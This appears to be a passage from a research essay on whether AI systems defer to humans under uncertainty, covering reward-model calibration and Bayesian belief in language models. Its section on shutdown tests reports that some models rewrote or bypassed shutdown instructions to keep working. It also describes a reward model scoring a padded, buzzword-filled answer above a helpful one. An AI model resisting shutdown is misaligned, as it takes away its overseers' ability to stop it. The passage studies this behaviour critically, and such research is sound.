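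*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) proposes a reward model closer to what Robbie needs. It treats the reward as uncertain and updates its belief from a few examples supplied when someone uses it. That belief could start broad and become specific to Harriet as she supplies examples.

### Unfamiliar outputs

A robot most needs to recognise its uncertainty when it proposes something unlike the training data. Pan and colleagues describe how training pushes a language model towards such outputs. In their example, a user asks for a brief, practical tip. The reward model gives a score of 8 to a helpful answer and 20 to a long one full of bold type and repeated buzzwords, with no sign that the second score is unreliable.

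Their calibrated intervals should be wider for such answers. But the guarantee that an interval contains the true reward assumes that new answers come from the same distribution as the calibration data, which stops being true as the language model changes. The last-layer method has a similar weakness, because it can detect an unfamiliar answer only if the list of numbers z captures what is unusual about it. If smoking and non-smoking rooms have the same z, the method assigns both the same uncertainty.

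Older evidence is discouraging too. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving, which found that an ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual error. Using that uncertainty to choose new examples for people to label worked no better than choosing them at random.

### Whether an agent uses a belief when it acts

Even a well-calibrated reward model wouldn't make a deployed language model defer. Developers normally use the reward model during training, and the finished system acts without it unless they also use it to select among several answers. The reward model's uncertainty may have led the language model to avoid certain outputs during training, but the finished system usually has no step where it computes a belief about U and compares acting with asking.

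A language model could still form such a belief internally. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) looked for one in small open models that recommend flights. The user has hidden preferences about price, duration, departure time and number of stops. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the user prefers.

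Gemma-2 9B agreed with an ideal Bayesian assistant 84% of the time after being trained to imitate it, and 69% of the time after being trained on the users' true choices instead. The original model's agreement was close to chance. Estimates of the user's preferences could be read from the trained models' internal states, and altering those states in the imitation-trained model changed its recommendations to some extent. But models whose internal beliefs were closer to the ideal assistant's on a given trial didn't reliably assign better probabilities to the flights.

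This is evidence that training can give a language model a belief that affects its choices, but not that the model uses the shape of that belief. The value of a flight is a weighted sum of its features, so the best recommendation depends only on the average preferences under that belief, just as a robot without a telephone needs only the average reward. The models also had to recommend a flight and couldn't ask a question first.

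Current models can calculate a posterior when someone sets out the problem for them. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that Gemma-4-31B-it, answering without step-by-step reasoning, found the most probable hypothesis but gave the wrong probabilities. With reasoning, it calculated them exactly. Finding the most probable hypothesis isn't enough for deference if the probabilities are wrong. A model that can calculate a belief on request also may not do so before it deletes a file or sends an email. None of these studies observed a deployed model deciding whether to act or ask based on a belief about U.

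### What shutdown tests can show

In their later paper, Benavoli and colleagues describe experiments by Schlatter and colleagues that tested whether language models let people shut them down. In a simplified version, a model has three tasks and learns during the first that starting the next one will get it shut down. Some models let this happen, while others rewrote or bypassed the shutdown instruction and kept working. Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released in 2025, sometimes resisted.

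The models didn't reliably accept shutdown in that setting, which matters whatever the reason. But these results don't establish whether a model resisted because it was confident that finishing the task was best for the user, because training had given it a habit of finishing tasks, or because it misunderstood the instruction. Compliance is just as hard to interpret, since a model may shut down only because it follows instructions, without any uncertainty about what people want.

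Most models resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, which normally takes precedence over the user's messages. This counts against the explanation that they resisted because of their beliefs about what the user wanted. If that were the reason, a more authoritative instruction should have made them resist less.

To test whether a model defers because it is uncertain, an experiment would have to vary the model's belief and check whether its decision to ask changes with Δ. For example, one plan could have a 99% chance of 12.9 and a 1% chance of −277, and another a 99% chance of 7.1 and a 1% chance of 297. Both have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of about 29, but Δ is 2.8 for the first plan and zero for the second. If asking lowers the payoff by 1, a model that acts on its belief should ask about the first plan and go ahead with the second.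 If the human is equally likely to answer wrongly at all stakes, the model should also stop asking about the first plan once it learns that the error rate is above about 11%.

A model could pass this test by doing arithmetic on the numbers in the prompt. To find out whether it forms such beliefs itself, researchers would have to make it infer the values from a person's earlier choices, as in the flight task, and let it choose whether to ask.
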